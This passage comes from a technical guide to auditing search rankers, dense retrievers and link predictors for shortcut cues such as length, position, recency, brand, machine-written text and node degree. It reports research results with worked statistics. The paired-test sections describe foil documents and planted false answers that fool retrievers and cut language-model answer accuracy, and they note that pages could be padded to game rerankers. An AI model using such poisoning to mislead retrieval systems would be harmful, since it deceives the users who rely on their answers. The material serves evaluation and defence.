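Whether a ranker should favor recent documents depends on the query. Someone who searches for election results wants today's count, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows that outdated documents can make a language model abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right. But a lawyer may need the law as it stood in 2010. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), systems with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on questions about the law after October 2014 than on earlier ones, while the gap was small without web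 search. Such questions need documents that apply to the date in question, and a ranker that simply prefers new pages gets this wrong.

Popularity needs the same check, because a team could easily assume that well-cited papers deserve a bonus. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried adding citation counts or publication dates to a ranker that suggests papers to cite. This generally lowered the share of queries with a correct suggestion, across all the combinations of weights it tested.

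To decide, a team can write down why the signal should help and for which queries, then compare rankers with and without it on each type of query. The labels should come from assessors who see the date or source only when the question depends on it, since otherwise they may reward the signal out of habit. The team should also consider how easily outsiders can fake the signal. The "last updated" line on a page is trivial to change, whereas a record of when the text itself changed is harder to manipulate.

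Agents sometimes use the signal in place of missing information. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products in a pair, the favoured shop's share of choices fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents had apparently used the shop as a proxy for a low price. That may be reasonable, but it is better to give them the actual price.

### Repairing the training data

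If the labels neglect some kinds of document, a team can repair this by sampling documents with low priors, collecting or writing queries that they answer, and having assessors label the results. It can also choose negatives that resemble the favoured documents. For example, if relevant passages are nearly always opening paragraphs, adding opening paragraphs from the wrong articles as negatives makes that cue less useful. In Valentini and colleagues' 50% condition, where the cue was equally common in both groups, it had no such effect, but they did not test any repair on real retrievers.

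Song and colleagues tested balancing directly. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which one was better, and varied how often the better one carried a particular shop's name. When an invented shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70–75% of equally good pairs, compared with about half when it was on the better product 50% of the time. With real shops, the models initially chose Amazon's product over an equally good one from a rival 54–63% of the time. Balanced training lowered this to 50–52%. Training in which Amazon had the better product only 20% of the time lowered it to 18–25%, so overcorrecting created a bias against Amazon.

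Balancing works only for cues that someone has identified, and it is harder with thousands of sources than with two. Hiding a field from the ranker is simpler, but also removes any legitimate information in it. Instructions are less reliable. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this did little and sometimes made the skew worse. Song and colleagues had more success telling the model that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

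After a repair, the auditor should repeat the shuffling test and compare findability for documents with high and low priors, using the original classifier to group them. The test set also needs new labels. If it was built the same way as the training set, many of the relevant documents the repaired retriever now finds will be unjudged, and counting them as irrelevant will make the repair look like a drop in performance.

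## Testing surface cues with paired documents

Length, repetition and the position of the answer take more work to test than a date or a shop's name, because changing them means changing the document's text. The auditor picks one cue, makes two documents that differ only in that cue, and has the ranker score both for the same query. After the auditor repeats this over many queries, a t-test shows whether the average score difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

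### The t-statistic

For $n$ pairs with mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose an auditor shortens five documents without removing the answer:

| Pair | Short version | Long version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.18 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.30 |

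The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.20, so $t = 0.20/(0.20/\sqrt{5}) \approx 2.24$. With five pairs, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result could be due to chance. If 250 pairs had the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ would be 15.8, far above the threshold of 1.97.

A large $t$ can therefore come from a large effect or from a large number of pairs. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the average difference in standard deviations (1.0 here), which can be compared across tests of different sizes. With 250 pairs, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations.

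Even a significant difference may be too small to change the order of results. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), an earlier framework for paired tests, therefore ignores differences below a threshold, set at the median gap between neighbouring results in the ranker's top ten. A pair counts as +1 if the first document's score is higher by more than the threshold, −1 if the second's is, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.15, the five pairs above count as +1, 0, +1, 0 and +1, for an average of +0.6.

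An average near zero can mean that a cue has no effect, or that it has strong effects in both directions. When MacAvaney and colleagues replaced relevant passages with the bare text of the query, the average for the EPIC ranker was +0.08. But its score rose by more than the threshold in 1,321 of 2,501 cases and fell by more than the threshold in 1,129.

The pairs came from three sources. Some were passages from an existing collection that differ in one measured property but match in another, such as a long and a short passage with the same number of query words. Others were made by editing passages. The rest were pairs that other researchers had made for other purposes, such as sentences before and after a fluent speaker corrected them.

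Matched pairs can miss a weakness that editing documents reveals. Length made little difference in matched pairs to rerankers built on the language models BERT and T5. Their averages were between −0.09 and +0.13 when the passages had the same relevance grade or the same counts of query words. But adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a relevant passage tended to raise its score, with averages of +0.13 for BERT and +0.27 for T5. The same edit tended to lower BM25's scores (−0.18). A website could therefore exploit the two neural rerankers by padding its pages.

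### Five tests on Wikipedia passages

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built their pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia passages in which annotators have marked facts as triples. A template turns a triple such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich) into the query "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They kept only facts for which a single sentence, the evidence sentence, contains both the entity and the answer. The annotations also show which other sentences mention either one, so the team could rearrange each passage with precise control over its contents. Each test used 250 queries:

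| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | Sentence with the entity but no answer, then neutral sentences |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Literal match | Same short name as the query | Longer name for the same entity |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence plus the rest of the passage |
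| Repetition | Evidence plus two sentences naming the entity | Evidence plus two sentences that don't |

A high $t$ is desirable in the answer test, because only the first document answers the query. In the other four tests, both documents contain the answer, so a retriever that scored documents only on whether they answer the query would have a $t$ near zero.

Fayyaz and colleagues ran these tests on six retrievers that compress each document into one embedding: two versions of Dragon, two of Contriever, RetroMAE and COCO-DR. Brevity, literal matches and early evidence had the strongest effects, often stronger than the presence of the answer, while repetition mattered less. In the literal-match test, $t$ was 14.4 for the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, which corresponds to a mean score difference of about one standard deviation. The original Contriever, which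 had not trained on relevance labels, tended to score documents without the answer higher than documents with it.

The position test is the easiest of the five to interpret because both documents contain exactly the same sentences. The repetition result is harder, since a passage with more information about the person in the query may deserve a higher rank.

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the brevity effect to compression. A single embedding has to represent the whole document, so every additional sentence dilutes the evidence. This would also explain why length mattered little in the earlier tests, where the BERT and T5 rerankers processed the query and passage together. Cutting a passage down to one sentence is also a more drastic edit than those in the earlier tests. A result for one kind of ranker may not apply to another.

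### The combined foil

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several cues in a foil, a document built to score well without containing the answer. The foil gives the entity's name twice, followed by a sentence that mentions the entity but not the answer. The competing document has the same four unrelated sentences before and after the evidence sentence. For a query about who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil mentions the game's mixed reviews, while the other document names Ubisoft in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town.

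The six retrievers scored the answer-bearing document above the foil in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. Two models that require more computation did little better. The rate was 7.6% for ColBERT, which stores an embedding for every token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 retriever trained for questions that require reasoning.

This is a worst case, not an estimate of how often these retrievers fail in practice. Few real pages put a fact among eight sentences about something else, and a search engine would often be right to rank such a page low. The two documents also differ in several ways at once, so the test can't isolate which cue caused the result.

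Fayyaz and colleagues measured the effect on generated answers by giving two language models one document at a time. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. With the foil, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, because the models sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information.

They also added a sentence with a plausible false answer to the foil. Five of the six retrievers scored this version above the true evidence in every pair, and the original Contriever did so in 98.8%. The false document reduced accuracy by 34% compared with no document. A system that retrieves ten passages would be less exposed, since the evidence might be among the other nine.

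### Why contrastive training rewards any useful cue

Most retrievers learn by contrastive training, which pulls a query's embedding towards a relevant document and pushes it away from others, called negatives. If $s$ is the retriever's score, the loss for a query $q$ with one relevant document $d^+$ and one negative $d^-$ is

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

In practice, the denominator includes many negatives. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, whatever the gap is based on.

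Suppose a retriever can't tell the two documents apart and gives them equal scores, so the loss is 0.69. It then starts adding one point to the score of every short document. If the relevant document is short and the negative long, the loss falls to 0.31. If it is the other way round, the loss rises to 1.31. The average loss depends on how often each case occurs:

| Share of pairs in which the relevant document is the short one | Average loss without the bonus | Average loss with the bonus |
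|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Training on balanced data would remove the bonus, but training on the 80% split would increase it to $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points, even though length is unrelated to the query.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, derive the general rule. Apart from a constant for each query, the ideal score is

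$$s^*(q,d) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(d \mid q)}$$

where the numerator is the probability of drawing document $d$ as a relevant example for the query and the denominator is the probability of drawing it as a negative. If a feature still separates the two groups once the query and the document's meaning are taken into account, it becomes part of the ideal score. The choice of negatives therefore matters as much as the choice of relevant documents.

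### Moving the evidence in the training data

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this account by controlling where the evidence appeared. They used GPT-4o-mini to write queries about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, and kept a query only if each of three rerankers scored the intended third clearly higher than the other two. They then trained eight language models, including the recent ModernBERT and Qwen3-0.6B, on four sets of about 41,000 queries each. In three of the sets, all the evidence came from a single third of the document, and the fourth set was balanced across the thirds. All four sets had the same mix of document lengths.

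All eight models came to favour the position they had been trained on. The table shows nDCG@10 for two of them, each on a different benchmark:

| Retriever | Evidence in the test document | Trained on beginnings | Trained on ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Early | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Late | 0.407 | 0.702 |
| ModernBERT-large | Early | 0.778 | 0.475 |
| ModernBERT-large | Late | 0.447 | 0.743 |

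Yu and colleagues measure sensitivity to position as one minus the ratio of the worst nDCG to the best, so 0 means position makes no difference. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.395 after training on beginnings, 0.409 after training on ends, and 0.068 after balanced training. Across models and benchmarks, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56–87% compared with the worst skewed training set. It did not make the retrievers worse overall. On the benchmark that all eight could run, balanced training gave the highest mean nDCG@10 for five models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

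The training sets were designed to differ only in where the evidence appeared, so the results strongly suggest that training data can set the direction of the bias. Architecture and pretraining also contribute. Before retrieval training, Qwen3's document embeddings depended mainly on the end of the text, but training on data with evidence at the beginning reversed this. The main uncertainty is whether the results apply to production systems, because the queries were synthetic and the training left out hard negatives (irrelevant documents that closely resemble relevant ones).

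Ordinary benchmarks can give higher scores to retrievers with this bias. In FEVER and HotpotQA, most of the evidence appears early, and retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and 0.338, compared with 0.357 and 0.284 after balanced training. In SciFact, where evidence is more spread out, retrievers averaged 0.393 after balanced training and 0.351 after training on beginnings. A team that chose a retriever by its average score across these three datasets would pick one that is worse at finding late evidence.

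### The dispute over machine-written text

Many retrievers rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human original, even when the two have the same meaning. Researchers disagree about whether this preference comes from pretraining, when the underlying model learns to predict words, or from later training on relevance labels.

The argument for pretraining depends on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a passage of $n$ words,

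$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns the three words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. Text written by language models usually has lower perplexity than human text. BERT predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so studies that use BERT compute a variant of perplexity.

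In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several sampling temperatures. A lower temperature makes the output more predictable. The ANCE retriever's average score rose as average perplexity fell, with a correlation below −0.8 on each of three datasets. However, changing the temperature might also alter the meaning slightly.

To deal with this, they used a two-stage regression. It first predicts perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote the passage, then estimates how the retriever's score changes with the predicted perplexity. Because authorship has only two values, this amounts to dividing the difference in average score by the difference in average perplexity. For example, if the machine versions score 0.5 points higher and their perplexity is 2 lower, the estimated effect is −0.25 points per unit of perplexity. The effect was negative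 and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset.

The calculation assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. This is doubtful, because Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages also tend to be shorter and to use more specific words. The regression would attribute the effects of those differences to perplexity. The regression is therefore good evidence that rewriting raises scores, but weaker evidence that perplexity is the reason.

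Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $L_1$ be the loss for predicting hidden words, $L_2$ the retrieval loss and $\mathbf{d}$ the document's token embeddings. They show that

$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \mathbf{d}} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial \mathbf{d}}$$

where $K$ contains only positive numbers and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A change that makes the text more predictable should then also raise its relevance score. The proof assumes a simplified linear model, in which the embeddings of a query and its relevant document point in exactly the same direction and retrieval training leaves the link between embeddings and words intact. It shows how pretraining could cause the preference, but not that it does so in real retrievers.

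*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (February 2026), the before-and-after comparison described earlier, points to relevance training instead. It calculates nDCG separately for human and machine passages and expresses the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, so negative values favour machines. On SciFact, Contriever went from +19.9% before training on MS MARCO to −25.5% after it. On NQ320K, it scored +17.7% before training on that dataset, +96.4% after training on the original passages, and −49.7% after training on a machine-written version of them. These changes are hard to explain by pretraining alone, since every version started from the same pretrained model.

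The study's other results are less clear. In three of eight tests, training on MS MARCO weakened or reversed a strong preference for machine text. Some of the retrained models had also become very poor at retrieval. One ranked the human version of a relevant SciFact passage first for 24.7% of queries before training and 3.0% after, so its preferences are weak evidence of how working retrievers behave.

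The study also tested perplexity directly by reattaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each trained retriever and checking whether the lower-perplexity passage in each pair received the higher score. It did in about half the pairs or fewer, and in only 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact. This is evidence against perplexity as the main explanation, but the reattached layer may no longer suit the encoder after retraining.

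Huang and colleagues' results help reconcile the two sides. In MS MARCO, passages labelled relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, so training on those labels can teach a retriever to prefer predictable text. The researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, using a score that runs from +1 if the top five results are all human-written to −1 if they are all machine-written. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although not always significantly, while results for the other eight were mixed. On MS MARCO, training with relevance labels moved Contriever's score from +0.280 to +0.012 and that of another retriever, SimCSE, from +0.384 to −0.053.

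Perplexity explains only a small part of this preference. Its correlation with the five label-trained retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03. Length does not explain the preference, since it persisted after Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine-written passages. Relevance training is probably the main cause, and perplexity is one of several cues it rewards. Pretraining may make those cues easier to learn.

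The same study tested two repairs. The first drew negatives only from passages that were relevant to other queries, so that positives and negatives came from the same pool. This reduced the average preference from −0.097 to −0.023 but also lowered retrieval quality. The second, which needs no retraining, averages the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions of the same text, then removes that direction from every document's embedding. On five datasets, this left between 10% and 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever.

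Wang and colleagues subtract the estimated effect of perplexity from each score, but this can overcorrect. On one dataset, ANCE went from favouring machine text by 21% to favouring human text by 35%. The subtraction would reduce the preference even if perplexity didn't cause it, because perplexity helps to identify machine-written text.

### What paired tests miss

Edits that isolate a cue more precisely may make the document less natural. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, tested repetition by adding a query word to the end of a passage, up to about ten times. They added the word "a" to the comparison passage to keep the lengths equal. This controls for length, but hardly any real page ends that way, so a ranker may react to the odd ending as well as to the repetition.

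They also used only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, for which the added word changed scores most. This suited their aim of finding the parts of the network that count words, but it would exaggerate the effect on a typical query. An auditor should draw queries at random and have someone read a sample of the pairs. Matched pairs of unedited documents are a useful check. A cue that matters in both kinds of test is probably a real problem.

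Paired tests also cover only the cues that someone thought of. Fayyaz and colleagues chose theirs after examining 60 retrieval failures. They found a long document in 33 of them and a mismatched name in 11. Position was a factor in only two, yet it had one of the strongest effects in the paired tests. A cue can therefore have a strong effect but rarely cause failures. In this case, the reason may be that most answers in the collection appear early. The classifier that Valentini and colleagues used to estimate the relevance prior can suggest further cues, since it doesn't need a list of them in advance.

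Testing cues one at a time misses interactions between them. To measure the interaction between two cues, the auditor needs four versions of each document. Suppose a plain version scores 1.0, a shorter one 1.2, one with the evidence moved to the start 1.1, and one with both changes 1.6. The separate effects add up to 0.3, but both changes together add 0.6, so the interaction accounts for the other 0.3, half of the combined effect. The auditor can calculate the interaction for each query and apply the same t-test to it.

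Testing every combination of five cues would take 32 versions of each document, so it makes sense to start with cues that often occur together. For example, the summaries at the top of news articles are often short and present evidence early. Documents optimised against a particular ranker can combine cues that rarely occur together elsewhere, so they need separate tests.

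## Comparing link predictors with a degree-only baseline

A link predictor, which looks for missing edges in a graph, can score well by favouring nodes that already have many edges. An auditor can measure how well this cue works alone by scoring each pair of nodes by the product of their degrees, $k_i k_j$, and ignoring everything else about the graph. This is the graph counterpart of the partial-input baselines used for text. Researchers call the product preferential attachment, after the tendency of well-connected nodes to attract new edges. It needs no training, and on the usual benchmark it beats many far more elaborate methods.

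### Why random negatives reward degree

In the usual benchmark, engineers hide a random share of a graph's edges and use them as positives. They draw an equal number of unconnected pairs at random as negatives. The predictor scores both groups, and the AUC measures how well the scores separate them.

Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, point out that the two groups differ in degree. A node with ten edges appears ten times in the list of edges, so a random edge is ten times as likely to end there as at a node with one edge. If $p(k)$ is the share of nodes with degree $k$ and $\langle k \rangle$ is the average degree, the node at the end of a random edge has degree $k$ with probability

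$$p_{\text{pos}}(k) = \frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k \rangle}$$

Dividing by $\langle k \rangle$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The nodes in negative pairs come from the list of nodes instead, so their degrees follow $p(k)$.

Take an invented graph of 1,000 nodes, of which 900 have two edges and 100 have 20. The average degree is 3.8. Only 10% of nodes have 20 edges, but they make up 20 × 0.1/3.8, or 53%, of the ends of edges. If the edges are otherwise random, the pairs divide as follows:

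| Pair | Degree product | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two high-degree nodes | 400 | 28% | 1% |
| One of each | 40 | 50% | 18% |
| Two low-degree nodes | 4 | 22% | 81% |

Counting ties as half, the degree product has an AUC of about 0.82, although this graph contains no other pattern to learn.

### The baseline's AUC for log-normal degrees

Many real graphs have degrees that roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that $x = \ln k$ follows a normal distribution with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Multiplying the density by $k = e^x$ and completing the square gives

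$$e^{x}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2s^2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-s^2)^2/2s^2}$$

The degrees in positive pairs are therefore log-normal too, with the same spread but with the mean of $\ln k$ raised by $s^2$.

The logarithm of the degree product is the sum of two such values. For negative pairs it has mean $2\mu$ and variance $2s^2$. For positive pairs it has mean $2\mu + 2s^2$ and the same variance, assuming that the degrees at the two ends of an edge are independent. The gap between a random positive and a random negative then has mean $2s^2$ and standard deviation $2s$. The AUC is the probability that this gap is above zero:

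$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2s^2}{2s}\right) = \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution.

| Spread $s$ | AUC of the degree product |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

A spread of 1 is not extreme, since it means that a node one standard deviation above the middle has 2.7 times as many edges as a node in the middle. On real graphs, Aiyappa and colleagues found that the baseline's AUC stayed close to this curve even where well-connected nodes tended to link to each other. An auditor can therefore estimate how strongly a benchmark rewards degree from the nodes' degrees alone, before training anything.

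### Twenty-six methods on ninety graphs

Aiyappa and colleagues tested 26 link predictors on 90 social, biological, technological, information and transport networks, hiding a quarter of each network's edges. Scoring each pair of nodes by the product of their degrees gave an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of the 26.

They then drew the negatives with the same bias as the positives:

1. Hide a random share of the edges as positives.
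2. Make a list in which every node appears once for each of its edges.
3. Draw two entries from the list at random.
4. Keep the pair as a negative if the two nodes are different, have no edge between them and are not already in the set. Otherwise, draw again.
5. Stop when there are as many negatives as positives.

With these negatives, the degree product's average fell to 0.54 and it came last. Other methods also changed places:

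| Method | Rank with random negatives | Rank with corrected negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Degree product | 13 | 26 |
| GCN, a graph neural network | 14 | 2 |
| node2vec, embeddings learned from random walks | 17 | 5 |
| Local path index, a count of short paths | 2 | 10 |
| GIN, another graph neural network | 9 | 20 |

The remaining 0.04 above chance may come from step 4. Pairs of high-degree nodes are the most likely to have an edge already, so the procedure rejects them more often and leaves slightly too few of them among the negatives.

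To check whether the corrected benchmark ranks methods better than the usual one, Aiyappa and colleagues also had each method recommend 50 neighbours for every node. The corrected benchmark's ranking was closer to the ranking on this recommendation task than the usual benchmark's was. They used standard settings for every method, so tuning could change where individual methods rank.

Engineers often train graph neural networks on the same kind of positive and negative pairs, so the bias affects the model as well as its score. In synthetic graphs of 3,000 nodes with planted communities, models trained with corrected negatives recovered the communities better across a wide range of difficulty. The advantage was clearer when node degrees were more uneven.

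The degree product can also expose a small improvement that comes from degree, even when it is a weak predictor by itself. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studied methods that multiply a count of shared neighbours, or a similar score, by a measure of how central the two nodes are. The best version averaged an AUC of 0.93 on eight networks, compared with 0.77 for the degree product. But with degree-corrected negatives, the gains from adding centrality became losses. A team that looked only at the gap in AUC would have concluded that degree was not a concern.

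Auditors should count degrees after removing the hidden edges. Otherwise, each hidden edge adds one to the degree of both nodes it connects, which nearly reveals that the pair is linked when the nodes have only one or two edges.

### Tighter matching on the dark web

Drawing both nodes in proportion to degree is not always enough. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,067 links between 383 sites on the Tor network. Two groups of directory sites send 94.8% of the links, and three-quarters of all sites link to no other site. A random negative pair therefore usually starts at a site with no outgoing links and is very easy to reject.

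For directed links, the baseline multiplies the source's outgoing links by the target's incoming links. Its AUC fell as the team matched the negatives more closely:

| How the team chose negatives | AUC of the degree product |
|---|---|
| Random unconnected pairs | 0.976 |
| Both nodes drawn in proportion to degree | 0.665 |
| Same source as the positive, and a target with a similar number of incoming links | 0.550 |

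The second method probably left so much signal because the directories already link to most of the popular sites. Their remaining unconnected targets are mostly unpopular. The team applied the strictest matching to every test negative, but could not apply it to about 13% of the training negatives because some sources had too few unconnected targets.

The team had also tried "hard" negatives, selected by graph structure or page content. The degree product scored even higher on these, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.989, so negatives that look difficult to a person do not necessarily control for degree.

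Under the strictest matching, logistic regression on graph and text features reached an AUC of 0.672. Two graph autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reconstruct a graph's edges, reached 0.899 and 0.906, so they had clearly learned something besides degree. Much of it seems to have come from the text of the pages, since an autoencoder given only page content scored 0.907, compared with 0.769 for one given only structural features. The results are weak evidence about ordinary sites, because only 6 to 26 positive test links per split started outside the directories. On those links, the autoencoders' AUC was about 0.78.

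### Annotation counts in drug-binding models

Degree can predict a label even when the negatives are not random. Drug researchers use models to predict whether a protein will bind to a small molecule, called a ligand. The training data include pairs that laboratories have measured and found not to bind, so engineers don't need to draw random negatives. *AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2021) showed that such models can still rely on the annotations a protein or ligand already has.

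The cue here is the share of a node's annotations that are positive:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

where $k_i^+$ counts the known binding partners of node $i$ and $k_i^-$ the known non-partners. The ligand Ripk1-IN-7 has one positive and two negative annotations in the training data, so its share is 0.33. Most ligands are much less balanced. Of the 10,416 in the data, 92% had only positive or only negative annotations, so a model can often guess the label of a new pair by recognising the ligand. Heavily annotated proteins and ligands also tended to bind more strongly, which strengthened the cue.

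Chatterjee and colleagues compared DeepPurpose, a deep-learning system that uses chemical structures and protein sequences, with a statistical model that uses only each node's counts of positive and negative annotations. In the main test, DeepPurpose had an AUC of 0.85 and the counts-only model 0.86, although DeepPurpose was slightly ahead on a measure that puts more emphasis on precision (0.65 to 0.61). They then separated the test pairs by whether the protein and ligand had appeared in training:

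| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Annotation counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Known protein and known ligand | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New protein and new ligand | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The counts-only model must score 0.50 in the last row, because it gives every pair of unknown nodes the same probability. DeepPurpose scored only slightly higher, which suggests that it had learned little chemistry that carried over to new molecules.

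Similar scores don't prove that two models use the same information, but a shuffling test gave more direct evidence. Chatterjee and colleagues randomly reassigned the chemical structures and protein sequences while leaving each node's annotations in place, and DeepPurpose's AUC stayed at 0.85. The model had used these features only to identify the nodes. This test is easy to run on any link predictor that uses node features.

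MolTrans models molecular structure better by representing molecules by their substructures, but its score still fell from 0.952 on known nodes to 0.575 when both nodes in a pair were new.

AI-Bind, the team's own system, treats proteins and ligands that are seven steps apart in the network of known bindings as non-binding, so that each node in the training data has both binding and non-binding labels. It also learns its representations of molecules from much larger collections that contain no binding labels. On the rebalanced data, it scored 0.745 for pairs of new nodes, 16% higher than DeepPurpose's 0.642. The paper reports a 24% improvement, which appears to compare AI-Bind's result with DeepPurpose's score on the original data. Some of the non-binding test pairs are also assumed not to bind, rather than measured. Distant pairs do bind more weakly on average, but part of the 0.745 may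 reflect agreement with that assumption.

Neural predictors also struggle with new nodes in other kinds of graph. *Disentangling Node Attributes from Graph Topology for Improved Generalizability in Link Prediction* (Chatterjee, Menichetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a leading predictor on a network of scientific collaborations. Its score fell from 71% to 12% when the researchers were new, while a simple neural network that used only the researchers' attributes scored 36%. On a benchmark of drug interactions, models based only on degree scored 0.99, and three leading neural models scored 0.91 to 0.95.

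### Reversed facts and tied scores

In knowledge-graph completion, a model receives a triple with its head or tail missing and ranks every entity as a possible answer. Ranking every entity avoids sampled negatives but still allows other shortcuts.

Link prediction benchmarks can contain the same fact twice, expressed through different relations. If the training data contain (Gabriel Lippmann, doctoral student, Marie Curie), a model can complete (Marie Curie, doctoral advisor, ?) by learning that one relation is the reverse of the other. In 2015 Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen showed that FB15k, then a standard benchmark, contained many such pairs, and they built FB15k-237, a version without them. Farahnaz Akrami and colleagues found in 2020 that embedding models were much less accurate on data without reversed and duplicate relations. They also found that two duplicate relations dominate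 another benchmark, YAGO3-10, which is why Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024) left it out of their experiments in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*.

To look for this leak, an auditor can count, for each pair of relations, how many facts under the first also appear under the second, in the same or the opposite direction. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 "doctoral advisor" facts also appear in reverse as "doctoral student". If engineers put a random 20% of triples in the test set, the reversed copy will be in the training set for 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, of the test questions about advisors.

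Keeping both copies on the same side of the split fixes this. Novák and colleagues did this with hyperlinks by hiding both directions whenever they hid a pair of sites. In a knowledge graph, it is enough to group the relations that the count identifies as near-copies. Applying the rule to every relation would also hide legitimate evidence. For example, knowing that someone lives in Paris is a fair reason to guess that they work there.

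Evaluation code can also introduce errors. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues reported in 2020 that some neural models gave many entities exactly the same score as the correct answer, and that some evaluation code ranked the correct answer first among these ties. Under that rule, a model that gives every entity the same score would get a perfect result.

If $g$ entities score higher than the correct one and $t$ others tie with it, its rank could be anything from $g+1$ to $g+t+1$. Evaluators can place it at random among the ties or use the average rank, $g + 1 + t/2$. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) describes the average-rank rule. If a model gives all 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 the same score, the reciprocal rank is 1 when the correct answer is placed first, about 0.0007 on average with random placement, and 0.00014 with the average rank.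 The formula in Shomer and colleagues' paper puts the correct answer last in any tie, which biases the score downward.

An auditor can check how the code handles ties by running it on a model that always returns zero. Ties also matter for the degree-only baseline because thousands of entities may have the same small number of edges.

### The PageRank shortcut

In an inductive benchmark, the entities in the test graph do not appear in the training graph, so a model can't succeed by memorising them. Shomer and colleagues found that this design often introduces a new shortcut, although it should remove ones like that in the drug data.

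One baseline ranks candidates by their personalised PageRank from the entity in the question and ignores the relation, so it returns the same list for "Who was Marie Curie's doctoral advisor?" and "Where was Marie Curie born?" Another, called tail degree, ranks entities by their degree alone. The measure for both was Hits@10, the share of questions with the correct entity in the top ten. Across eleven datasets, PageRank scored on average 31% below the best published method, and tail degree scored 84% below it. On the eight inductive datasets among them, the averages work out at 24% and 81%. On one inductive dataset outside this group, PageRank beat the best trained model by 22.5% to 14.6%.

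An auditor of a knowledge-graph model needs more than one baseline. Degree alone explains little in these graphs, partly because the popular answers to a question about a birthplace differ from those to a question about an employer. A stronger baseline would count how often each entity has already been the answer for the relation being queried.

PageRank works in these benchmarks because of how researchers build them. They pick random starting entities in an existing graph, collect the surrounding edges as the training graph, and remove those edges. They then build the test graph the same way from what remains. Entities that belong together usually have several short routes between them, so they stay close after the removal. Unrelated entities often have only one or two routes and end up far apart. PageRank scores 2.7% on FB15k-237 itself but averages 42.7% on four inductive datasets cut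 from it. Across 25 datasets, the correlation between PageRank's score and the difference in distance between wrong and right answers was 0.87.

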